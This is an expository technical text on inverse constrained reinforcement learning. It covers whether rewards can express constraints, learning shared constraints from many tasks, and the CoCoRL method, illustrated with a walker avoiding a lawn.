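A small example proves both results. An agent chooses once between two actions. Action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the budget for expected cost is 1/2. If the agent chooses A with probability $x$, its expected reward and expected cost are both $x$. The expert maximizes $x$ subject to $x \le 1/2$, so it chooses A with probability 1/2.

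Suppose IRL explains this mixture with a reward of $u$ for A and $v$ for B. The expected total is then

$$v + (u-v)\,x,$$

which is a straight line in $x$. A straight line can have its maximum at $x = 1/2$ only if it is flat, so $u = v$. But then every $x$ is optimal, including $x = 1$, which costs twice the budget. This proves Proposition 1.

In a second task, A has a reward of 3 and everything else stays the same. The expert again chooses A half the time. A penalty $p$ on A explains this on the first task only if $1 - p = 0$, and on the second only if $3 - p = 0$, so no single penalty explains both. Changing B's reward as well doesn't help, because the expert's choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. This proves Proposition 2.

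A compromise penalty used for both tasks works badly. With a penalty of 2, the agent never chooses A on the first task, which is safe but gives up a reward of 0.5. On the second task it always chooses A, which exceeds the budget. With a penalty above 3, the agent is safe on both tasks but earns nothing, while the expert earns 0.5 and 1.5 respectively.

Lindner and colleagues use a slightly different example in their proof. Each action has its own cost, with its own budget of one half, so the even mixture is the only policy that satisfies both budgets. This example supports the stronger conclusion that no reward guarantees safety. Every MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state, and here both deterministic policies break a budget. In the version with one cost, a reward that penalizes A does guarantee safety, but the expert's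 behavior is not optimal under it.

### How common the problem is

Proposition 1 extends beyond this small example to almost every soft constraint that changes the expert's behavior. Suppose a finite MDP has one cost, and every policy that would be optimal without the constraint exceeds the budget $b$. The expert then uses the whole budget, because otherwise it could earn more reward by mixing in a little of a better policy that exceeds the budget. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so for all but finitely many values of $b$, none of them has a cost of exactly $b$, and the expert has to randomize.

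Any reward that explains the expert must then make optimal several deterministic policies whose mixture has the expert's occupancy measure. The costs of these policies average to $b$, but no policy has a cost of exactly $b$, so at least one is over budget.

This argument applies only to experts that randomize, and many do not. In the 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári points out that randomization is hard to defend in many applications because it makes decisions harder to explain and reproduce. An expert limited to deterministic policies would choose B on both tasks above, and any penalty larger than 3 would explain that choice.

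Proposition 1 is also about what happens when someone optimizes the learned reward from scratch. An imitation method that matches how often the expert takes each action will choose A half the time and stay within the budget, even though always choosing A would score just as well under its learned reward.

### Three ways around the results

With a budget of zero, neither result applies. The expert never chooses A on either task, and any penalty above 3 explains both choices. More generally, suppose the total rewards of any two policies differ by at most $D$ on every task, some policy satisfies the constraint, and each deterministic policy that breaks it has an expected cost of at least $\kappa$. Then a penalty weight above $D/\kappa$ gives the same optimal policies as the constraint on every task. This weight can be very large when violations are rare. If an action gains 1 in reward and leads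 to a violation once in a thousand times, the weight has to exceed 1,000.

The exception for zero budgets also assumes that costs are never negative. Subtracting one half from both costs in the example gives costs of $1/2$ and $-1/2$ with a budget of zero, which leaves the problem unchanged. The multi-task method by Kim and colleagues allows negative costs, so its budget of zero can describe a soft constraint.

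Kim and colleagues reply in a footnote that Proposition 2 does not apply to their method, because it learns one cost function for all tasks but scales it differently for each. In the example, a cost of 1 on A with a multiplier of 1 on the first task and 3 on the second makes the even mixture optimal on both. They add that Proposition 2 explains why running ordinary IRL on the combined data would not be enough. They are correct, but they concede that the tasks share a cost function and a budget, and that the penalty has to be worked out again for each new task.

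Separate multipliers do not remove the ties behind Proposition 1. With a multiplier of 1 on the first task, always choosing A is still as good as the mixture. The algorithm by Kim and colleagues handles this by returning an even mixture of the policies from all rounds of multiplier updates. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and changes each round by a tenth of the gap between cost and budget. The agent chooses A for 20 rounds, until the multiplier reaches 1, and then alternates between A and B. After 1,000 rounds, the returned policy chooses A 51% of the time. This policy comes from repeatedly comparing the cost with the budget, and no single reward produces it.

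Entropy regularization avoids Proposition 1 but not Proposition 2. It removes the ties, as it did on the lawn. With $\beta = 1$ and no constraint, the agent would choose A 73% of the time on the first task and 95% on the second, so the budget limits its choice on both. A penalty of 1 on the first task makes the two actions equally good, and choosing A half the time is then the only optimum. But the second task needs a penalty of 3 to get the same result. If the penalty is 2 on both, the agent chooses A 27% of the time on the first task and 73% on the second.

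| Version of the example | Can a reward that explains one task guarantee safety on it? | Can one fixed penalty explain both tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | No |
| Budget of zero | Yes | Yes, if it is above 3 |
| Separate multiplier for each task | No | No, but one cost function can |
| Entropy regularization | Yes | No |

Propositions 1 and 2 both concern positive budgets, Proposition 1 with unregularized experts and Proposition 2 with penalties of a fixed size. Neither rules out learning a strict prohibition as a penalty. With entropy regularization and a separate multiplier for each task, the equivalence that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved applies to each task separately.

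The experiments by Lindner and colleagues are consistent with this reading. In grids of 100 cells, the agent earned rewards at goal cells, and random budgets limited how often it could visit ten other cells. The experiments tested three ways of using IRL to learn something shared across the demonstrations. One averaged the rewards inferred from each demonstration, another learned separate rewards together with a shared penalty, and the third was given the true rewards and learned only the shared penalty. None of them learned safe policies, even when the new rewards came from the same distribution as the old ones. The main experiments used maximum entropy IRL, so ties between policies probably don't fully explain the failures. Because the constraints were soft, the experiments provide little evidence about how a shared penalty would do with a strict prohibition.

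### Constraints and the reward hypothesis

These results are part of a wider debate about what rewards can express. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. Szepesvári argued in 2020 that constrained problems count against the hypothesis, because a CMDP cannot in general be rewritten as an MDP with the same states and actions.

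Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that solving the penalized problem with the right multiplier is enough to solve the constrained one, and compares the resulting ties to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy has the same expected result, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Likewise, always choosing A is as good as the even mixture while the multiplier is 1, but it violates the constraint, so the multiplier would rise and make A the worse choice.

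Another difference is that the best action in a CMDP can depend on where the agent usually starts, whereas an ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting point. In Szepesvári's example, the agent starts in a left or a right state and can move from left to right. Moving adds 1 to the total reward but subtracts 1 from a second total, whose expected value must not fall below zero. Starting on the right adds 1 to both totals. Suppose only the first step counts. If the agent starts on the left half the time, it can always move. If it starts there 60% of the time, it can move in only two thirds of those cases, and if it always starts there, it can never move.

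This matters less in practice than it may seem. Szepesvári notes that a finite CMDP with $n$ constraints always has an optimal policy that randomizes in at most $n$ states. Methods for ordinary MDPs also remain useful as long as the algorithm keeps adjusting the multiplier. Two papers from the following year make similar arguments. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards produces the desired policy. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that fixed rewards cannot express a broader class of problems that includes CMDPs, and solves these problems as a game in which the reward changes during training.

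### Sets of acceptable policies

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and colleagues, addresses the question more generally. One way to specify a task is to list the acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if exactly those policies are optimal. Suppose there are two states with the same two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states. Any reward that makes both of these policies optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both states, so no reward expresses this task. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) still treats this result as a limit on what rewards can express.

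Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, worked out when several constraints can separate finite sets of acceptable and unacceptable policies that a single reward cannot. A single reward with a minimum total can separate the two sets only if no mixture of acceptable policies has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of unacceptable ones. Several constraints can separate them as long as no mixture of acceptable policies has the same occupancy measure as any single unacceptable policy.

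In the example from Lindner and colleagues' proof, an even mixture of A and B is acceptable, but always choosing either one is not. Because the acceptable policy is a mixture of the unacceptable ones, a single threshold cannot separate them, but the two budgets can. For the two-state task, Miura requires the discounted number of times the agent takes the second action to be between 2 and 8. Always taking it gives 10 and never taking it gives 0, while both acceptable policies fall within the range.

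### Ranking the imperfect policies

So far, the question has been which policies are optimal or acceptable. Skalse and Abate argued in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023) that a reward should also rank the other policies correctly, because learning algorithms rarely find the optimum in complex environments. They note that without this requirement, whether a reward can express deterministic behavior is a nearly trivial question, since every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward.

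Skalse and Abate show that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. A constraint does not give such a ranking. In the example with a budget of one half, increasing $x$ improves a policy up to $1/2$, but any policy above $1/2$ ranks below every policy within the budget. The expected total reward is linear in $x$, so it cannot rise and then fall. They prove that no reward gives the right ranking for a constraint of this kind, except in degenerate cases, such as a constraint that every policy satisfies.

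By this standard, strict prohibitions are a problem too. Suppose that less cost is always better, and that reward matters only between policies with the same cost. Skalse and Abate prove that, again with degenerate exceptions, no single reward reproduces this strict order of priorities. For example, add an action C with a reward of 0.5 and no cost. Any penalty on A above 0.5 makes C the best action, which agrees with the prohibition. But compare always choosing B with a policy that chooses C 99% of the time and A 1% of the time. The prohibition ranks B higher because B never violates it. A penalty on A must exceed 50.5 to produce that ranking. If the policy chooses A only once in a thousand times, the penalty must exceed 500.5, and no finite penalty is large enough for every rate of choosing A.

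A large penalty can replace a prohibition in determining the best policy, but not in ranking the policies below it. With a penalty of 2, the best policy is safe, but a policy that breaks the rule 1% of the time still scores far better than a safe policy that earns nothing. This matters for learners that cannot eliminate mistakes.

### Whether budgets are rational

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) replied most directly to Szepesvári in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They proved that a reward can represent a set of preferences exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for rational choice under uncertainty, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over from one time step to the next. They then showed that a CMDP can violate two of the standard axioms, independence and continuity.

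The example with a budget of one half violates both. Independence requires that if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it when a coin toss might replace either one with the same third outcome. Always choosing B ranks above always choosing A, because always choosing A breaks the budget. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether you get your choice or B. Choosing A then gives you A half the time, which is within the budget and earns 0.5, while choosing B earns nothing. The preference has reversed, even though the coin toss would replace either choice with B.

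Continuity requires that some gamble between the best and worst options be exactly as good as the middle one. Here the even mixture is best, always choosing B is second, and always choosing A is worst. Any gamble with even a small chance of "always A" exceeds the budget, so it ranks below always choosing B. Removing that chance leaves the even mixture, which ranks above always choosing B, so no gamble is exactly as good as always choosing B.

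This can be read as a defense of rewards, since they can express any goal that is rational in this sense, or as a reason to doubt that the axioms cover every reasonable goal. Which reading is better depends on what the budget is for. If the gardener allows one crossing in ten walks to limit wear on the grass, what happens on the other walks matters, and the reversal makes sense. The reversal is harder to defend when a single violation is a disaster. After the coin toss, the agent would take the forbidden action with certainty, and the only justification would be that the coin could have landed the other way. A strict order of priorities satisfies independence and violates only continuity. Bowling and colleagues note that Hausner had already extended the standard theory to such cases in 1953, by dropping continuity and using several utilities instead of one.

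*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives also violate independence, because they set minimum requirements. It accepts that a single number can combine several drives, and attributes the problem to the form of each drive. Other researchers avoid the question by keeping rewards and constraints separate. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), for example, uses a reward for the agent's mission and a logical formula for the norms it must follow.

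### Adding memory to the state

The impossibility results assume that the reward depends only on the original states and actions. If the state also records how much of the budget the agent has used, a reward can stand in for a constraint in more cases. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multiplier to the state and let it change while the agent acts. In the example, an agent that faces the same choice repeatedly would choose A while the multiplier is below 1 and B while it is above 1. It would therefore alternate between them and stay close to the budget on average.

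*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that tracks the remaining budget and changes the reward to minus infinity once the budget runs out. Given ten choices and a total budget of 5, the agent could choose A five times and would then have to choose B. This changes the constraint, because the budget must now hold on every run, not just on average. The 2026 paper instead adjusts the reward by a bounded amount, which makes it possible to prove limits on both the lost reward and the violations.

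These methods need a known cost function so the agent can track its accumulated cost. A learner that has only demonstrations does not know which cost the expert is tracking, so it would have to infer the cost function before it could add the accumulated cost to the state.

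## The view that many tasks with known rewards reveal a shared constraint

We can learn little about the rule for the lawn from one errand, but the same rule usually applies to every errand. Suppose the walker also goes to a bench and a shed, and we know what each trip is worth to them. They step on gravel to reach the bench, so gravel is allowed. They go around the grass on every trip, even when crossing it would save 20 steps. In 2023 Kim and colleagues built a method on this idea. The rewards change from task to task while the constraint stays the same, so the constraint should explain what the experts avoid in every task.

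### Recovering the shared part of a reward

The idea first appeared in work on inferring rewards. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits a person's reward into two parts. The learner knows $R_t$, the reward for task $t$, and has to infer $\theta$, which stays the same across tasks and represents safety concerns and general preferences. The person maximizes $\theta + R_t$ on every task. In parallel parking, for example, it is easy to reward a car for ending up in the space but harder to specify that it should not box in its neighbors.

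A learner that chooses the tasks can find $\theta$ by binary search. Suppose we know that the penalty for crossing the lawn is between 0 and 16. We set an errand on which crossing saves 8 steps. If the walker crosses, the penalty is at most 8, and if not, it is at least 8. On the next errand, crossing saves 4 steps if the walker crossed the first time and 12 if not. After four errands, we know the penalty to within 1. In the construction by Amin and colleagues, the person can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state with a reward of zero, so one demonstration halves the range for every state at once. The number of tasks grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the desired accuracy, and doesn't depend on the number of states.

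The search needs an upper limit on the penalty, and the theorem assumes that every entry of $\theta$ has absolute value at most 1. A prohibition doesn't fit this assumption. If the limit is 16, a walker who may not cross refuses at 8, 12, 14 and 15, and the search ends with a penalty between 15 and 16. If the limit were 1,600, the search would end near 1,600. A soft constraint doesn't fit either, because there may be no single $\theta$ that explains the behavior on every task, as Proposition 2 shows.

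Usually nobody can set the tasks so freely. For tasks that arrive in an arbitrary order, Amin and colleagues give up on identifying $\theta$ and count mistakes instead. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and if it falls short of the person's best policy by more than $\epsilon$, the person demonstrates the right behavior. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true $\theta$ and acts on the value at its center. Each mistake cuts the ellipsoid through the center, which limits the total to

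$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

mistakes, where $d$ is one less than the number of states. For the seven states of the lawn example and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, that is about 385. In the worst case the number has to grow at least in proportion to $d\log(1/\epsilon)$, so a much better algorithm cannot avoid mistakes altogether. The bound holds even for tasks unlike any before. But a person has to check every task, and if $\theta$ stands for a safety rule, some of the mistakes will be violations.

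### Ruling out candidates on a grid

In 2018, Glen Chou, Dmitry Berenson and Necmiye Ozay posed the same problem for constraints in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. Their algorithm assumes that any better route the expert didn't take is unsafe, so it needs to know the dynamics and objective of each task. If the constraint were a penalty in an unknown objective, a learner couldn't tell whether the expert made a move to avoid the penalty or to do better on the task.

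A small example shows how quickly a few tasks narrow down the possible constraints. In a grid of 25 cells, the forbidden cells form a U. At first, any set of cells could be forbidden, so there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, candidates.

| Demonstrations | Candidates left, using only the cells the expert visited | Candidates left, also using the shorter routes it declined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
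| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Two cells remain in doubt. Every shorter route through one also passes through the other, so no further task can show whether the first, the second, or both are forbidden.

A long route that the demonstrator declined doesn't show which of its cells is forbidden, so Chou and colleagues also change one short stretch of a demonstration at a time. If a better route differs from the demonstrated one in a single cell, that cell must be forbidden.

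Even with unlimited tasks, this evidence covers only the edge of a forbidden region. A walker who can't jump has to cross the edge of a lawn to reach the middle, so a forbidden edge is enough to explain why the expert avoided that route. For a system that moves at most $\Delta x$ per step, they prove that demonstrations can show a state to be unsafe only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the edge. The tasks may not reveal the whole edge either. When the objective is path length, a straight demonstration reveals no constraint, since no route is shorter, and the long straight sides of a forbidden region tend to stay unproven. A planner that avoids only the cells proven unsafe could therefore still enter forbidden ones.

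The method can handle imperfect experts if we know roughly how imperfect they are. In one experiment, people steered a simulated car around an obstacle. The algorithm treated routes that scored more than 10% better than the driver's on the task's objective as certainly unsafe, and routes with a smaller advantage as less likely to be unsafe. It made larger errors than in the other experiments.

### One constraint for many policies

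Kim and colleagues replaced the search over routes with reinforcement learning. Their single-task algorithm uses the three-level game that Hugessen and colleagues later simplified. In each round, it picks the cost function that best separates the expert from the policies of all rounds so far, and a regularization term keeps that choice from changing sharply between rounds.

This tends to forbid far too much. With entropy regularization, the learner tries everything with some small probability, including the bench and the gravel, which the expert had no reason to visit on the way to the door. Putting a cost on the bench then widens the difference between learner and expert, and the objective has no penalty for adding that cost. The best choice in the game is therefore to put the maximum cost on every place the expert never went. The resulting policy still reaches the door, but it won't go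 to the bench even when a task requires it.

The multi-task version uses the same cost function for all $K$ tasks, while each task has its own known reward $r^k$, its own policy and its own multiplier:

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\;\max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K\ge 0}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[G_{r^k-\lambda^k c}(\pi_E^k)-G_{r^k-\lambda^k c}(\pi^k)\Big].$$

The algorithm considers only cost functions that give every expert a total cost of zero or less, and every policy has a budget of zero. If costs cannot be negative, no place that any expert visited can carry a cost. The errand to the bench therefore rules out a cost on either the bench or the gravel. The grass keeps its cost because every expert who would have gained from crossing it went around.

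### How many tasks would identify the constraint

Costs are linear in the occupancy measure, so the occupancy measures of policies that satisfy the constraint lie on one side of a flat boundary. An expert that uses its whole budget lies exactly on that boundary, and enough such experts determine where it is. Lemma 3.2 by Kim and colleagues requires as many linearly independent expert occupancy measures as there are state-action pairs, each optimal for its task and using the whole budget. The true cost function is then the only one, up to scaling, that gives all these experts the same total cost.

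For a picture in two dimensions, give the walker three options at the gate: crossing the lawn at a rate $x$, cutting across its corner at a rate $y$, and otherwise taking the path. Suppose crossing costs 1, cutting the corner costs one half, and the budget is one quarter. The safe policies are those with

$$x + \tfrac{1}{2}y \le \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

On one errand the expert crosses 20% of the time and cuts the corner 10% of the time, which uses the whole budget. Many lines pass through this point, so we can't tell how the two offenses compare. On another errand, where the corner saves more, the expert crosses 10% of the time and cuts the corner 30% of the time. The boundary is the only line that passes through both points. We also need to know that the expert was at the limit on both errands. We can tell this from the known rewards when a policy outside the budget would have earned more.

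The lemma's count is slightly too high. This example has three state-action pairs, but any third expert on the line would be a combination of the first two. In general, occupancy measures must be consistent with the transition probabilities, which reduces the number of independent directions. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions in each, $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent experts at the limit are enough to fix the boundary. They determine the cost function up to scaling and potential shaping, with the budget adjusted to match.

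For a grid of 100 cells with four moves in each, the lemma would require 400 experts, and the lower count would require 300. The lemma also requires each expert's occupancy measure to lie in the interior of the attainable set, so the expert must take every available action some of the time. That excludes strict prohibitions, because an expert who is forbidden to step on the grass never does. Without entropy regularization, it also excludes nearly everything else, because a reward-maximizing expert mixes over all actions only if all policies that use up the budget are equally good. Kim and colleagues call the assumptions quite strong.

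### Safety on average

Their second condition doesn't require identification. It assumes that tasks come independently from a fixed distribution, and it promises that a constraint learned from enough of them works well on average over that distribution. Lemma 3.3 gives the number of tasks as

$$K \ge O\!\left(\log\frac{|\mathcal C|}{\delta}\cdot\frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal C|$ is the number of candidate cost functions, $T$ is the length of a task, $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error and $\delta$ is the chance that the promise fails. With that many tasks, the average cost difference between learner and expert is close to its true value for all candidates at once.

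Theorem 3.5 then says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, one of the cost functions found during training leads to policies $\pi^\tau$ for tasks $\tau$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[G_{c^*}(\pi^\tau)-G_{c^*}(\pi_E^\tau)\big]\le \bar\epsilon T+3\epsilon T,$$

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[G_{r^\tau}(\pi^\tau)-G_{r^\tau}(\pi_E^\tau)\big]\ge -2\epsilon T.$$

The first line limits the excess of the true cost $c^*$, and the second limits the loss of reward.

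The term $\bar\epsilon T$ is the regret from the training game, as in the single-task guarantee. One of the three $\epsilon T$ terms comes from estimating the cost difference on a limited number of tasks. The other two come from tasks on which the learned constraint rules out the expert's behavior. The proof shows that at most a share $\epsilon$ of tasks are like this, and the error on each can be as large as $2T$. The learner can earn less reward than the expert only on these tasks, because on all others the expert's policy is among those the learner may choose.

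A new task has no expert whose cost could serve as the budget, so the learner uses a budget of zero. For this to work, the theorem assumes that the experts' true cost averages zero or less across tasks, and that every candidate constraint allows at least one policy.

The guarantee is loose. For 1,000 candidates, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the underlying inequality requires about 2,100 tasks if cost differences are scaled to between -1 and 1, as in the proof. The lemma as stated multiplies this by $T^2$. Even with that many tasks, the average excess cost could still be 30% of the task length, plus the regret. The number of candidates matters much less, since having a million would raise the 2,100 to only about 3,500.

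An average can also hide rare but severe violations. Suppose one errand in a hundred leads past a flower bed, and the learned constraint lets the walker trample it, incurring a cost of 1 at every step of that walk. This adds only 1% of the task length to the average cost, well within the permitted 30%.

### Experiments with simulated ants

Kim and colleagues tested the single-task algorithm on a simulated four-legged ant that earns reward by moving forward. In one version its speed had to stay at or below 0.75, and in another it had to stay on one side of a sloping line. The experts were policies trained with the true constraint using constrained reinforcement learning, and each provided 20 trajectories. The learned constraint had to be a linear function of speed in the first version and of position in the second.

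After ten rounds, the error in the learned constraint was 0.006 for speed and zero to three decimal places for position. The policies got slightly more reward than the experts. Their true cost was lower than the expert's for position and slightly higher for speed. These results are averages over three random seeds. The constraint could be recovered here because its form left very little to learn.

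With random noise added to the experts' actions, the algorithm no longer recovered the exact constraint, but its policies earned more reward than the noisy experts and were about as safe. This agrees with the theory, which assumes the experts are safe but not that they are optimal.

Kim and colleagues also compared their method with the one by Chou and colleagues, whose position constraint had an error of 0.311 and led to many more violations. But they adapted the older method because they considered it infeasible to sample routes of over 1,000 steps in a 30-dimensional state space. They used entropy-regularized reinforcement learning to find better routes and replaced the integer program with a regression. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how the older approach scales than of how well it works on the problems it was designed for. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues still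 described a similar trade-off. Methods that use the optimality of each demonstration directly need little data but usually require known dynamics and a known form of constraint, while ICRL can work without either but needs additional behavior to learn from.

The multi-task experiment is the most direct test of the main idea. The ant had to reach one of ten goals in the rightmost column of a maze, from either of two starting points. It could walk through walls, but each step inside one cost 1. A network learned which places were walls from demonstrations of all ten tasks, without trying out policies in the real maze. Kim and colleagues compared it with a network trained on a single task and with two ways of combining ten single-task networks. After dividing the maze into 100 cells, we can count the errors in their published maps:

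| Training | Open cells marked as walls | Goals marked as walls | Walls missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Ten networks, averaged | 16 | 6 of 10 | 0 |
| Ten networks, maximum | 33 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| One network for all ten tasks | 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The single-task network learned nonexistent walls that would block more than half of the tasks. All the errors are in the direction the theory predicts, since the networks marked places as forbidden when their experts had no reason to visit them. Averaging ten such networks doesn't help much, because when one expert crosses a cell, most of the other networks still mark it as forbidden. With joint training, one expert's visit can mark a cell as allowed for all tasks.

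This is good evidence that demonstrations from several tasks can correct the overly cautious constraint inferred from one. It is weaker evidence about new tasks, because the policies were tested on the same ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations. The experts were again simulated, by combining a route planner with trained controllers, and the learner knew every reward. The ten goals and two starts also took the experts through most of the open maze. Liu and colleagues accordingly list the method in their survey among those for deterministic environments that the demonstrations fully cover.

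The maze also falls outside the condition for identification. Its walls are in effect a strict prohibition, and ten tasks are far fewer than 300. The network recovered the map anyway, probably because the experts covered the open space and nearby points in the maze tend to be either all open or all blocked.

### Whether exact recovery matters

Kim and colleagues call exact recovery of the constraint a "red herring" on realistic problems. It requires knowing the constraint's value for every action in every state, which takes an unrealistic amount of varied data from optimal experts. They argue that it is also unnecessary, because errors do no harm in states the learner will never have a reason to visit. The experiment with noisy experts supports this, since the policies were safe even though the constraint was slightly wrong.

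The argument depends on future tasks resembling past ones. Suppose the training errands lead to the door, the bench and the shed, and none of them gives the walker a reason to enter the flower bed. One candidate constraint forbids only the grass, and another also forbids the flower bed. Both lead to the same behavior on every training errand, so the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. If the walker then has to reach a compost heap, and going through the flower bed saves 10 steps, the two constraints lead to different routes because only the first allows the shortcut.

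The algorithm can return either one from the same expert behavior, depending on how the learner explored during training. If random actions sometimes took the learner into the flower bed, the algorithm has probably forbidden the bed, and the walker makes a detour that may be pointless. If the learner never went there, training did not raise the flower bed's cost, and the walker may trample it.

The theorem's guarantee weakens only slightly when the mix of tasks changes slightly. If a share $q$ of future errands are of a new kind and the rest are as before, the average excess cost rises by at most $2qT$. With 5% new errands, the rise is at most a tenth of the task length. If all errands are new, the bound is uninformative. So Kim and colleagues are right that a robot doing familiar work doesn't need the exact constraint, but for unfamiliar work, the parts of the constraint that the old tasks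 left undetermined can matter. Amin and colleagues' mistake bound does cover the trip to the compost heap, but it requires someone to be there to object when the walker heads for the flowers.

### Choosing more informative tasks

If the available tasks leave part of the constraint open, the learner can request more informative ones. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) does for constraints roughly what Amin and colleagues did for rewards. The algorithm models the constraint with a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and an uncertainty at each point. It samples several plausible constraints from this model and finds the most uncertain point on each one's boundary. Then it chooses a start and a goal such that the best route between them should touch the boundary there, and requests that demonstration from the expert.

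On the lawn, this means sending the walker from one side of the flower bed to the other. The bed is allowed if they walk straight through it, but some part of it is forbidden if they go around. Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle, a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm, and it recovered the constraints more accurately than using randomly chosen tasks. Like the 2018 method, it assumes that the dynamics and objective are known. It also needs an expert who will perform tasks on request, so it can't be used with recorded data alone.

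Experts with different preferences can help reveal a shared constraint, much as different tasks can. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues (2026), one expert preferred grass and another preferred rocks, so they took different routes to the same goal. Over 50 repetitions, the algorithm found about 96% of the forbidden cells, and about 87% of the cells it marked were forbidden. A version that fitted a single reward to all demonstrations reached 94% and 86%, so most of this accuracy did not depend on separating the two preferences. The false alarms included ordinary cells that neither expert had visited. False alarms were more common with very few demonstrations, and slightly more common in larger grids, where 20 demonstrations cover a smaller share of the cells.

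*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses the multi-task method as a component in training functions that a controller can use to keep a system safe. The constraint the method recovers also depends on the dynamics of the system in the demonstrations. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) identifies this constraint as the set of states from which the system can no longer be sure of avoiding failure, which is larger than the set of failure states.

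## The view that safety does not require identifying the constraint

A learner can obey a rule without knowing what the rule is if it keeps to behavior it knows is safe. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues used this idea in an algorithm called Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). It uses demonstrations from experts who have the same constraints but different rewards, and it doesn't need to be given the rewards. Because all the demonstrations are safe, CoCoRL can infer which other behavior must also be safe without identifying the constraints themselves.

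Suppose an expert walks around a lawn. A learner can conclude that the lawn is off limits only if it knows what the expert gave up by going around, which is why most inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) methods assume a known reward. But the learner can conclude that the route is safe if it trusts that the expert obeyed the rules, regardless of why the expert chose it.

### Why mixtures of safe policies are safe

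CoCoRL describes each policy by $\mathbf f(\pi)$, its expected totals of $d$ features, such as steps on grass or time spent speeding. It assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features, $c_i=\phi_i\cdot\mathbf f$, with weights that the learner doesn't know. Each constraint becomes $\phi_i\cdot\mathbf f(\pi)\le b_i$, so the policies that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary in feature space. Together, the constraints define a region with flat sides, called a polytope.

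Now take $k$ safe experts and a policy $\pi$ whose feature totals are a weighted average of theirs, with weights $\lambda_j\ge 0$ that add up to 1. For every constraint,

$$\phi_i\cdot\mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_j\lambda_j\,\phi_i\cdot\mathbf f(\pi_j)\;\le\;\sum_j\lambda_j\,b_i=b_i.$$

The policy is therefore safe, and we can show this without knowing the cost weights or the budgets. All such averages of the demonstrations form their convex hull. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

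The hull of finitely many points has finitely many flat faces, and each face gives an inequality of the same form as a constraint. CoCoRL infers a CMDP by treating the faces as costs with budgets. An ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can then search the hull for the best policy under any new reward.

The simplest way to follow a mixture of experts is to pick one at random before each task and follow it to the end. Averaging the experts' action probabilities in each state instead can be unsafe. Suppose the first expert never goes near a gap in the hedge, but its policy would step onto the lawn if it got there. The second expert walks to the gap and stays on the gravel, so neither ever touches the lawn. The state-by-state average walks to the gap half the time and then steps onto the lawn half the time, so it steps onto the lawn on a quarter of walks. Weighting each expert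 by how often it visits a state avoids this, because the first expert then has no influence at the gap.

Following a randomly chosen expert is safe whatever the features are, because its expected cost is the average of the experts' costs. A new policy that matches the experts' feature totals is safe only if the features capture everything the costs depend on. If the features count steps on grass but not steps in the flower bed, two policies with the same totals can do very different amounts of damage to the flowers.

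### An example with three walkers

The walker in the earlier example has three options at the gate. It crosses the lawn at a rate $x$, cuts the lawn's corner at a rate $y$, and otherwise takes the path. The true rule is $x+\tfrac12y\le\tfrac14$, but the learner isn't given this rule. It observes three walkers whose errands are unknown. The first never leaves the path, so its point is $(0,\,0)$. The second is at $(0.2,\,0.1)$ and the third at $(0.1,\,0.3)$. The hull is the triangle with these points as its vertices.

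A policy that crosses on 10% of walks and cuts the corner on 15% is inside the triangle, because

$$(0.1,\,0.15)=0.3\,(0,\,0)+0.3\,(0.2,\,0.1)+0.4\,(0.1,\,0.3).$$

The learner can conclude that this policy is safe. Its true cost is 0.175, which is indeed below the budget of 0.25.

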